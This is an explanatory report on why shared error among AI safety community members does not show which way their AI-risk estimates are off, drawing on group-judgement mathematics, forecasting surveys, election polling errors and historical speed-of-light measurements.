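# Why shared error in the AI safety community does not show whether it overestimates or underestimates AI risk

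## The AI safety community, its risk estimates and the inference in question

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, organisations and forum writers who work on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly the risk that AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Others come from the rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong, a website focused on probability and the biases of human reasoning. As a group, the community's members think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than most other people do.

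Critics argue that members of the AI safety community are too similar for their agreement to provide much evidence. They read the same texts, meet at the same events and depend on the same few funders, so if one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong in the same way. Critics often add that the community exaggerates the danger, but whether its estimates are too high is a separate question from how far to trust them.

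The network has no membership list and no agreed doctrine. Members distinguish several camps, including the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (one of the oldest organisations in the field), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people at the AI developer Anthropic, who tend to view racing to build advanced systems more favourably. Still, members resemble one another enough that some of the sharpest complaints about the resemblance have come from inside the network.

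### The charge of homogeneity

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, drawing on five years' experience of effective altruism, published objections to what its members call "value-alignment", which she took to mean roughly a shared worldview and priorities. Organisations like to hire value-aligned people because they work together with little friction. Cremer thought this preference reinforced itself. Leaders fund and promote people who think as they do. Members prize intelligence so highly that anyone who questions a leader's decision risks seeming not to have understood it. People who feel out of place leave or never join, and those who remain trust one another's judgement above that of outside experts.

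Cremer's most concrete evidence came from surveys of moral views. In the 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She saw two possible explanations. Consequentialism might be correct and effective altruists better at seeing it, or something else, such as selection, shared reading or groupthink, might explain their agreement. She did not claim that the survey could decide between these explanations, and she admitted that data on how differently members think were scarce. She thought that a movement this uniform would lose feedback, and in the long run would make mistakes and fail to correct them.

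"Doing EA Better" is a 2023 essay of more than 20,000 words by about ten members of the effective altruism movement. Most of them worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and grants. Drawing on research on collective intelligence, they argued that the quality of a group's beliefs depends more on its make-up and norms than on the rationality of each member, and they thought effective altruism did badly on both. They described its typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties with a degree in philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics from an elite university. They added that a small number of closely connected funders paid for most of the work, so a researcher with a deep criticism had good reason to keep quiet. They also distrusted the movement's habit of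 putting numbers on everything, because a probability for something as speculative as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the figure one happens to start from.

The contributors concluded that the community was at serious risk of blind spots, and they doubted its ability to forecast existential risks in particular. Their main example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors. It collapsed in November 2022, and few people closely involved with the money had foreseen the danger.

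These examples point in different directions. Cremer remarked in passing that members adopt extreme predictions because other members have made them, which would tend to push a risk estimate up. In the FTX case, the same people failed to notice a threat to themselves. Both essays argue that the community's errors will go uncorrected, but neither argues that those errors will mostly be exaggerations.

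### How likely different groups think a catastrophe is

The best-known comparison of risk estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups' estimates differed most on AI.

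A year later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Response rates were similar across most of the groups they checked. The survey is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the organisation behind it. Each respondent received one of three similar questions about extinction. The most widely quoted was how probable it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

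The newest figures come from a three-year panel survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP*. The survey's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute published the main results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the experts' overall estimates for an AI catastrophe in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

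| Group and year | What they estimated | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | The same | 4.75% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
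| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of these groups overlap with the AI safety community, but none of them is the community itself. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The closest available figure for the community as a whole comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual members have published figures too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety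 researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

So the community's estimates are well above those of the other groups, but it is harder to say how far above because the questions differ. Humanity could be disempowered without anyone being killed, and the 2026 panel's catastrophe could leave most of humanity alive and in charge. The same person could consistently answer 25% to the summit's question and 5% to the panel's. The question put to AI researchers also had no deadline, which can raise the answer but not lower it.

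The choice of average also matters. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The units may matter too. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but even a much weaker effect would be large.

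Some of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is comes from disagreement about how fast it will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to estimate risk under different rates of progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI by 2030 were only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then matched or surpassed the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Superforecasters do not always give lower estimates than experts. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

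### What "too high" means for an event that happens once

If someone estimates a one-in-two chance that a fair die will land on six, the estimate is too high even if the die does land on six, because the evidence supported one in six. With dice or the weather, repetition eventually reveals the mistake. For example, one can take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a tenth of them.

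Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, held experts to account by tying each forecast to a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

Even if humanity survives, waiting to see what happens would provide little evidence about which risk estimate was better. Suppose Anna gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10% and Ben gives it 1%. If humanity is still here in 2100, the evidence favours Ben by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, because he gave survival a probability of 99% and Anna gave it 90%. After three quarters of a century, an observer who began evenly split between them should be only about 52% confident in Ben. Extinction would favour Anna by ten to one, but nobody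 would be alive to use that evidence.

A risk estimate must therefore answer to the evidence available when someone makes it. Write *p* for a group's estimate and *p\** for the probability that the available evidence supports, meaning the one that a well-informed reasoner with no leaning either way would reach. The group's error is easiest to measure in log-odds, a scale on which a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

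error = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p\**/(1 − *p\**))

The error is positive when the estimate is too high and negative when it is too low. Suppose a group estimates the risk at 10%, which is −2.20 in log-odds. If the evidence supports 2%, or −3.89, the group's error is +1.69 and its estimate is too high. If everything about the group stays the same but the evidence supports 30%, or −0.85, the error is −1.35 and the estimate is too low.

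Nobody knows *p\**, and careful people may disagree about what a given body of evidence supports. The evidence may support only a range, in which case an estimate is too high if it lies above the whole range. Under this definition, people can also change their estimates without having been wrong. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, a panel expert who said 5% in 2026 may well have to say 10% a few years later, but 5% may still have been the right estimate given the evidence available in 2026.

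A critic cannot show that the estimates are too high by pointing out that humanity is still here. Nor can a worried researcher show that they are too low by pointing out how bad extinction would be, since that affects how much a given probability matters and not what the probability is. Evidence about the direction of the error has to come from less direct sources: the arguments themselves, the way people came to accept them, or related forecasts that do resolve. As an example of the last, Harford mentions that we may learn something about larger losses from smaller losses of money or life, which can be observed.

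### From likeness to exaggeration in two steps

With that definition in hand, the critics' reasoning comes apart into two steps:

1. The members of the community are alike, so they share their errors.
2. They share their errors, so they overestimate the risk.

Cremer and "Doing EA Better" argue for the first step, that the community's members share a large part of their errors. This is open to dispute, because the evidence that members think alike is weaker than the evidence that they are demographically similar, and the camps within the community disagree about a good deal. But the claim is plausible enough, and this report assumes it for the sake of argument because the more interesting question is what follows from it.

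The second step is the one in question. People share errors when their mistakes are related to one another, but they overestimate when their common answer is higher than *p\**. Someone could know everything about how the mistakes are related and still know nothing about how the common answer compares with *p\**.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, for example, reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the same extinction question the AI researchers answered. The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the human experts. Models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so it would be odd to treat these as 241 independent estimates, or to conclude from their closeness that 10% is too high or too low.

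The second step of the inference probably tempts people because the estimates are so far apart. The community puts the risk at something like 25%, and superforecasters put it well under 1%. Even allowing for differences in wording, they can hardly both be right, and the community's homogeneity seems to explain how so many clever people could have made the same mistake. But this explanation assumes that the community is the group that is wrong. A reader who trusts the superforecasters has a reason to think the community's figure is too high, but the reason is that trust, and the similarity of the community's members only helps to explain the error once the reader has assumed it.

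If the community had formed around the opposite conviction, its founders would have found the case for danger weak, its funders would have paid for work on other problems, and its members, just as alike as the real ones, would now agree that the risk is 0.1%. A critic could accuse them of shared error just as fairly, and by the second step of the inference, they too would be overestimating the risk.

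## What shared error does to a group's estimate

The standard mathematical results on group judgement use squared errors, which are the same whether a group's estimate is too high or too low by a given amount. They therefore give the same result for the AI safety community as for an imagined community with an equally large shared error in the opposite direction.

### An identity without a sign

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 30, and their estimates are 38, 40 and 42. Three other people estimate it at 22, 20 and 18. The first group's average is 10 too high, and the second group's is 10 too low.

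| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 38, 40, 42 | 22, 20, 18 |
| Errors | +8, +10, +12 | −8, −10, −12 |
| Average squared error of the members | 102.67 | 102.67 |
| Spread | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Squared error of the group's average | 100 | 100 |

Spread here means the average squared distance between the members' estimates and their group's average, so it is low when members give similar answers. In both columns, the spread equals the difference between the other two squared figures (102.67 − 2.67 = 100). This holds for any set of estimates. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004), a survey of ways to combine machine-learning models, gives a short proof.

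Call the right value *t*, the group's average *m* and a member's estimate *x*. The member's error is the distance from the member to the group's average, plus the distance from that average to the right value:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives:

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

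(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread.

In his lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. His example is a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. In Page's figures, the crowd's squared error (0.6) equals the average squared error of the individual guesses (2,956.0) minus the variance of the guesses (2,955.4). A typical visitor was wrong by about 54 pounds (the square root of 2,956), while the crowd's average was wrong by less than one pound. These three numbers don't show whether the crowd's average was too high or too low.

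Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the identity is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The average squared error is the square of the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and the spread and the group's squared error are the squares of the other two sides. If you know two of the sides, you can work out the length of the third, so you can find the size of the group's error this way, but not whether its estimate is too high or too low.

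The identity partly supports the critics, because it shows that averaging does little to correct errors that a group's members share. If two people estimate 20 and 40 when the right value is 30, each is wrong by 10, but their average is exactly right. If both say 40, each is still wrong by 10, and so is their average. When a group's members share their errors, its average is about as wrong as its typical member and in the same direction, which could be too high or too low.

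### Communities that might have formed

Using the identity requires the right value, which nobody has for AI risk. One can still ask how large a group's error is likely to be. To do so, imagine that the community had formed many times over, with different founders, texts and accidents, and look at how its average estimate varies. Brown and colleagues reason in the same way about neural networks, which turn out differently each time depending on their training data and random starting values. For a group of *n* members, the expected squared error of the group's average has three parts:

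expected squared error = *b*² + (1/*n*) × *V* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *C*

Here *b* is the bias, the average error across all the imagined communities. *V* is the average variance of a single member's error. *C* is the average covariance between two members' errors, which is positive when members of the same community tend to be wrong in the same direction. As the group grows, the *V* term shrinks towards zero, but the *C* term does not, and *b* stays the same.

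Critics who show that members share their errors have shown that *C* is large. To show that members overestimate the risk, they would have to show that *b* is positive or find other evidence about the direction of the error. For instance, the claim that alarmed people are more likely to join the community is a claim about *b*.

An example in log-odds shows how much *C* can matter. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds. The community has 100 members and no bias, and each member's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each member's estimate then has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 1.9% and 12.5%.

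If the members' errors are independent, the variance of the group's average is 1/100 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so the average typically lands between 4.5% and 5.5%. Suppose instead that the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.6, as it would be if 60% of the variance in each member's error came from something all the members share, such as the same few books. The variance of the group's average is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604 and its standard deviation is 0.78, so the average typically lands between 2.4% and 10.3%.

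| Members | Typical range of the average, independent errors | Typical range of the average, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% to 12.5% | 1.9% to 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 2.3% to 10.7% |
| 10 | 3.7% to 6.7% | 2.3% to 10.5% |
| 100 | 4.5% to 5.5% | 2.4% to 10.3% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 2.4% to 10.2% |

With a correlation of 0.6, almost all the gain from averaging comes from the first few members. A group of *n* members whose errors have correlation *ρ* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent members, so the 100 members here are equivalent to only 1.66. However large the group, this number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits for sources with related errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

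The 0.6 is only an illustration, but real groups run into similar limits. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Averaging more forecasters helped, but five to ten representative forecasters were enough for most of the benefit. The limit can be much tighter for AI models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, asked models for rough numerical estimates and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. About 87% of the squared error came from mistakes that the copies shared, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Squaring an error removes its sign, so the 87% would be the same whether the copies had guessed too high or too low.

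*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI agents built on one underlying model and concludes that varying their prompts cannot remove an error they all share. The human equivalent would be to recruit a hundred more people who had learned about AI risk from the same sources.

Homogeneity therefore makes a large error much more likely. If their errors were independent, the 100 members would almost never settle on a figure twice as high as the evidence supports. When the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 17% of the imagined communities put the risk above 10%, and about 18% put it below 2.5%. Critics are right that such a community could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but its estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

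### Why members cannot see the problem from inside

The variance of 0.604 measures how much the group's average varies across communities, most of them hypothetical. The spread within the actual community is a different quantity. Brown and colleagues show that the expected spread equals the average variance of the members minus the variance of the group's average. Here that is 1 − 0.604, or 0.396, a standard deviation of 0.63. Members disagree less with one another when they share more of their errors.

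Suppose the community's estimates happen to average 10.3% when the right answer is 5%. About two thirds of its members will then give figures between roughly 6% and 18%. They will disagree a lot, and some will think others far too gloomy, but the right answer will be just below the range where most of their estimates fall.

Statistics calculated from the members' answers would also be misleading. An analyst who saw 100 estimates with a standard deviation of 0.63 and assumed they were independent would divide 0.63 by the square root of 100 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about 0.06. The true figure is 0.78, about twelve times as large. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the answers alone, because a shared error moves all of them together.

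Members can come to share errors by deferring to one another. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay that recommends giving much weight to other people's opinions, concedes that doing so can lead to double-counting or even groupthink. Suppose one member privately thinks the risk is 80% and announces it. A second privately thinks 40%, averages the two figures and announces 60%. A third also privately thinks 40%, averages that with both announced figures and announces 60% too. The three announced figures average 67%, while the private views average 53%.

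The members have counted the first speaker's opinion more than once, which raised the group's figure only because the first speaker was the most worried of the three. If the first speaker had privately thought 20% and the other two 60%, the reports would have averaged 33%, below the private average of 47%. To know which way deference has pushed a group, one has to know who spoke first and whether that person was right.

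The community formed only once, and its founders were alarmed, so a critic could reasonably object to treating their views as an accident that might have gone the other way. If we hold the founders fixed and imagine rerunning everything else, their influence appears in every rerun, so it belongs in the bias rather than the covariance. But the bias is positive only if the founders' views pushed the estimate above what the evidence supports. Their alarm suggests that the community's estimate is higher than it would have been under calmer founders, but an estimate shaped by calmer founders might have been too low.

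### What low diversity does not imply

Under the identity, less diversity means more error only when the members' individual accuracy stays the same. If less diversity always meant more error, it would be a problem for the community even if the direction of the error were unknown. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the expected error of a group of machine-learning models as average bias plus average variance minus diversity (leaving out noise that no model could remove), and stresses that greater diversity reduces the error only if bias and variance do not change.

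When a group's diversity changes, its members' accuracy often changes too. Wood and colleagues trained groups of small and larger neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed with one another more, but the larger ones did better as a group because each was much more accurate. People who understand a subject well also tend to agree about it. Astronomers, for example, agree that the Earth goes round the Sun, and adding people who disagreed would not improve the group's answer.

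Wood and colleagues also found that combining models of a single type does not reduce their bias. Mixing different types makes the group's bias smaller than the average bias of its members, because some of the differences cancel out. This is probably the best mathematical argument for wanting people with other backgrounds in the AI safety community. But it is a reason to expect smaller errors, and it would apply equally to a community that underestimated AI risk.

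A group's estimates can be widely scattered and still have a badly wrong average, as long as the members' individual errors are even larger. In one of Romaniega's examples, the spread between two estimates rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of their average becomes more than forty times larger. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page, an expert on diversity, mistakenly said that a large collective error requires diversity to be small, and explained the "madness of crowds" as the work of like-minded people who are all wrong. Page has been more careful elsewhere, and has written that choosing the most diverse group for its own sake makes little sense.

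There is also some evidence from real forecasts. Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional forecasters. When the forecasters disagreed more, their average tended to be further from the truth. One likely reason is that people disagree more and make larger errors on hard questions. Whatever the reason, a critic cannot take close agreement as a sign that a group has made a large error, let alone an error in a particular direction.

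Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong and whose writing did much to shape the AI safety community, raised a more basic objection. In *The Error of Crowds* (2007), he disputed the idea that the identity gives people a reason to adopt the average opinion. He argued that the identity is true by algebra alone, so it would hold just as well if one weighed the experts on a scale and treated their weights as estimates of the price of oil. It therefore provides no information about how opinions form or whether to trust them.

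He also showed that the apparent lesson depends on squaring the errors. In his example, a professor tells a class that every student has missed the right answer in the same direction, but will not say which. The professor will deduct marks equal to the square root of each student's error, so the students would do worse on average if they all adopted the class average. For the three estimates of 38, 40 and 42, the errors are 8, 10 and 12, and the students would lose an average of 3.15 marks. If they all adopted the average of 40, each would lose 3.16.

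Yudkowsky still thought the students should talk to one another, because they might find the catch in the problem. So the value of talking cannot come from the arithmetic of averages. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson defended deference by saying that people should average their probabilities and then each choose the best action, which differs from averaging single-number guesses. Yudkowsky accepted this as a defence of deference, but not of the argument from the identity. He thought the real question was whether a person can reasonably believe they are a better judge than the average member of the group.

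He added that the decomposition does not apply to the logarithmic score, a natural way of grading probabilities, but Wood and colleagues prove a version that does, provided one combines the estimates by averaging their log-odds. If one averages the probabilities instead, the group's score is still at least as good as the average member's, but the benefit depends on the outcome, so nobody can measure it from the members' disagreement alone.

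The point about direction still holds under any measure that counts a miss of +10 and a miss of −10 as equally bad. The professor's students are in much the same position as someone who accepts that the AI safety community shares its errors. They know they are all wrong in the same direction, but they have to look at the problem on the blackboard to find out which direction it is.

### The floor at zero

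Shared error pushes estimates in a particular direction in one case, when the right answer is close to zero. A probability cannot be negative, so if the right answer is 0.1%, a group's estimate can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100.

Suppose the evidence supports 0.1%, and the group's average again has a standard deviation of 0.78 in log-odds and no bias. The average then typically falls between about 0.05% and 0.22%. Both ends of that range are equally far from the right answer in log-odds, but in percentage points the upper end is about 0.12 too high and the lower end only about 0.05 too low. Because the upward misses are larger in percentage points, the mean probability across all the imagined communities is about 0.135%. The median is still 0.1%, since half of the communities land above the right answer and half below.

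So a critic who believes the true risk is tiny can argue that shared error makes the group's expected probability somewhat too high. The effect grows as the shared error gets larger. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.78, the expected probability would be about 0.6%, six times too high. That is still far below the 25% that the median attendee gave at the 2026 summit of leaders in the field.

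The argument also depends on the right answer being below 50%. The effect disappears at 50% and reverses above it, because probabilities have an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the evidence supported 95%, the group's expected estimate would be between 93% and 94%, so shared error would tend to make the group slightly underestimate the risk.

The same skew appears within a single group, which is why the AI researchers' mean was so far above their median. Comparing groups by their medians or their average log-odds avoids this effect.

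### Discounting a group and correcting it

Someone who thinks that a group's members share their errors should give the group's estimate less weight. If they think the group exaggerates, they should also lower the estimate itself before weighing it. People often confuse these two adjustments because both lead someone who already doubts the danger from AI to a lower number.

Take two outsiders who learn that the community of 100 puts the risk at 20%. One is a sceptic whose own best guess is 1%. The other is undecided and starts at 50%. Both are unsure of their starting figures, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, which gives the sceptic a typical range of 0.2% to 4.3% and the undecided outsider one of 18% to 82%. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, each of them should move part of the way from their own log-odds towards the group's:

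new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (group's estimate − old estimate)

*w* = 1.5² / (1.5² + variance of the group's average)

If the outsiders think the members' errors are independent, the variance is 0.01 and *w* is 0.996, so both should end up very close to the group's figure of 20%. If they think the correlation is 0.6, the variance is 0.604 and *w* falls to 0.79. The sceptic then ends up near 11% and the undecided outsider near 25%.

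Discounting the group for shared error thus lowered the sceptic's final estimate and raised the undecided outsider's, because each stayed closer to where they had started. A third outsider who started at 20% would stay there and only become less certain.

Believing the group is biased has a different effect. Suppose both outsiders also believe the community overestimates the risk by 1 in log-odds. They should then read its 20% as about 8%, and both their estimates end up lower than before. If they believe it underestimates the risk by the same amount, they should read its 20% as about 40%, and both estimates end up higher.

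| What the outsider believes about the group | Sceptic, starting at 1% | Undecided outsider, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no bias | 20% | 20% |
| Shared errors, no bias | 11% | 25% |
| Shared errors, overestimates by 1 in log-odds | 5% | 13% |
| Shared errors, underestimates by 1 in log-odds | 22% | 42% |

These figures depend on how much correlation the outsiders assume. With a correlation of 0.3 the sceptic would end at about 15%, and with 0.9 at about 9%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which develops a general method for pooling estimates from experts whose errors may be related, also finds that the pooled result is sensitive to its assumptions. The calculation behind these figures also assumes that the outsiders formed their starting estimates independently of the community. An outsider who had already been persuaded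 by some of the community's arguments would count the same evidence twice.

Even if the members' errors were perfectly correlated, so that 100 members provided no more evidence than one, the sceptic should still end between 8% and 9%, because one reasonably well-informed person who says 20% is still some evidence. To stay close to 1%, the sceptic has to think either that the members are poor judges even as individuals or that the community tends to overestimate the risk. For example, if each member's error had a standard deviation of 3 and the correlation were 0.6, the sceptic would end at about 2.5%. Either explanation could be true, but the sceptic would need evidence for it beyond the fact that the members are alike.

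## Which way shared errors fell in polling, physics and other fields

In some fields the right answer eventually becomes known, so we can check which way a group's shared errors went. Election polling has the best record of such errors. Pollsters work separately, but they struggle to reach the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote. They learn how wrong they were soon after publishing their final figures.

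### A natural experiment with 608 elections

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls came from the last three weeks of state-level campaigns for president, senator and governor. For each poll, they took the Republican's share of support for the two main parties and subtracted the Republican's share of the actual vote, so a positive error means that the poll overstated the Republican's support.

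The typical error (the root mean square) was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Intervals meant to contain the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls. Yet the errors for all three offices centred on roughly zero, so the polls did not favour either party over the whole period.

This pattern could arise because each poll is noisy, or because all the polls of an election miss together, in a direction that changes from one election to the next. Averaging helps distinguish the two explanations because it removes noise but leaves shared error. The averages of the real polls scattered much more widely around the election results than the averages of simulated polls did, even when the simulated polls had twice the normal sampling variance.

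The researchers then fitted a model in which every election has its own shared error, a shift in log-odds that affects all its polls. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they fitted the same model to simulated polls with no shared error, they got only about 0.2 points. These are averages of absolute values, so a 2-point miss counts as 2 whichever party it favoured.

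Each election is a little like one of the imagined communities in the previous section. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call the error shared by an election's polls its "bias", but in the earlier formula that error belongs to the covariance *C*. Polling had a substantial *C*, but its counterpart of *b*, the average signed error across all the elections, was close to zero.

The polling errors in the 608 elections were not independent, though. When polls of one race in a state overstated support for a party, polls of other races there tended to do the same, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. Unexpectedly high turnout among one party's supporters, for example, can skew every poll in the state in the same direction.

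### Whether the polls kept a steady lean after 2014

Later elections look less balanced at first. The table gives the average error in the lead, which is the gap between the two parties. An error of 2 points in one party's share is an error of 4 points in the lead, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ones above. The figures up to 2024 come from *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The 2026 figure comes from Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), which uses a slightly different set of polls.

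| Election | Party the polls overstated | Average error in the lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Democrats | 3.1 points | AAPOR |
| 2018 | Democrats | 0.1 points | AAPOR |
| 2020 | Democrats | 4.6 points | AAPOR |
| 2022 | Republicans | 0.6 points | AAPOR |
| 2024 | Democrats | 2.7 points | AAPOR |
| 2026 | Republicans | 3.5 points | Morris |

Polls have underestimated each party about equally often since modern polling began in the 1930s, according to AAPOR. By early 2026, they had overstated support for Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, and many people expected them to do so again, but three misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting lean. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, and 20 tosses have about a 98% chance of containing such a streak.

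In August 2026, G. Elliott Morris, who runs a polling newsletter, tested whether past polling errors predict the next one in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, using August polls of competitive Senate races since 1998. The average error over the previous four election cycles correctly predicted the direction of the next error in 10 of 14 cycles, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 9% of the time. In 2014, the past average suggested that polls were understating Democrats by two points, but they were overstating them by seven. Each point of average past error was associated with an error of 0.57 points in the same direction in the next cycle (standard error 0.38), so the true relationship could be zero or quite strong.

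Even specialists could argue for polling error in either direction. Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026) quotes the elections analyst Sean Trende, who said nine days before the vote that he could think of reasons the polls might be underestimating either party. One reason they might be underestimating Democrats was that pollsters had overcorrected for earlier misses.

The final national polls for the House of Representatives put Democrats about 9 points ahead, but they were on track to win by about 14. Correcting the polls for the 2024 error would have lowered the expected lead to about 6 points and increased the error from 5 points to 8. Democrats also beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Morris attributes most of the error to turnout models, especially those that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger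 on the midterms than in 2016*, suggested that the industry's efforts to stop undercounting Republicans may have contributed to the new error.

Close agreement among polls did not show how large their error was either. The 2024 polls agreed so closely that some observers suspected pollsters of adjusting their results to match one another. AAPOR found no evidence of this, and the polls were more accurate than in 2016 or 2020. A researcher who analysed 6,375 Senate election polls from 1990 to 2022 reported, in a comment on the blog post *Survey Statistics*, that their errors had become smaller and more uniform.

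### The speed of light

Physicists have shared errors too, some lasting much longer than an election cycle. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes a series of speed-of-light measurements that agreed with one another and were all too low. The series began with an experiment that Albert Michelson started in 1929 and two collaborators finished after his death.

| Published | Measured by | Result (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Difference from today's value |
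|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 | −18 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 | −21 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 | −21 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 | −16 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 | +1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 | +4 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | 0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | 0 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was about 17 km/s too low. In 1957 he noted that eight results from six investigators, using four different methods, had agreed about twice as closely as their stated errors would suggest. He found it remarkable that the results had all erred in the same direction, because each method had its own possible faults.

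Birge's explanation was that an experimenter who gets a result far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus, and stops looking when the result comes close to it. An experimenter whose first result is near the accepted value doesn't look for faults at all. This habit pulls results towards the accepted value from above and below, so the direction of the shared error depends on whether that value is too high or too low. Isaac points out that Birge had helped to establish the accepted value himself. In 1934 he had suggested the same 299,776, based partly on early data from Michelson's last experiment.

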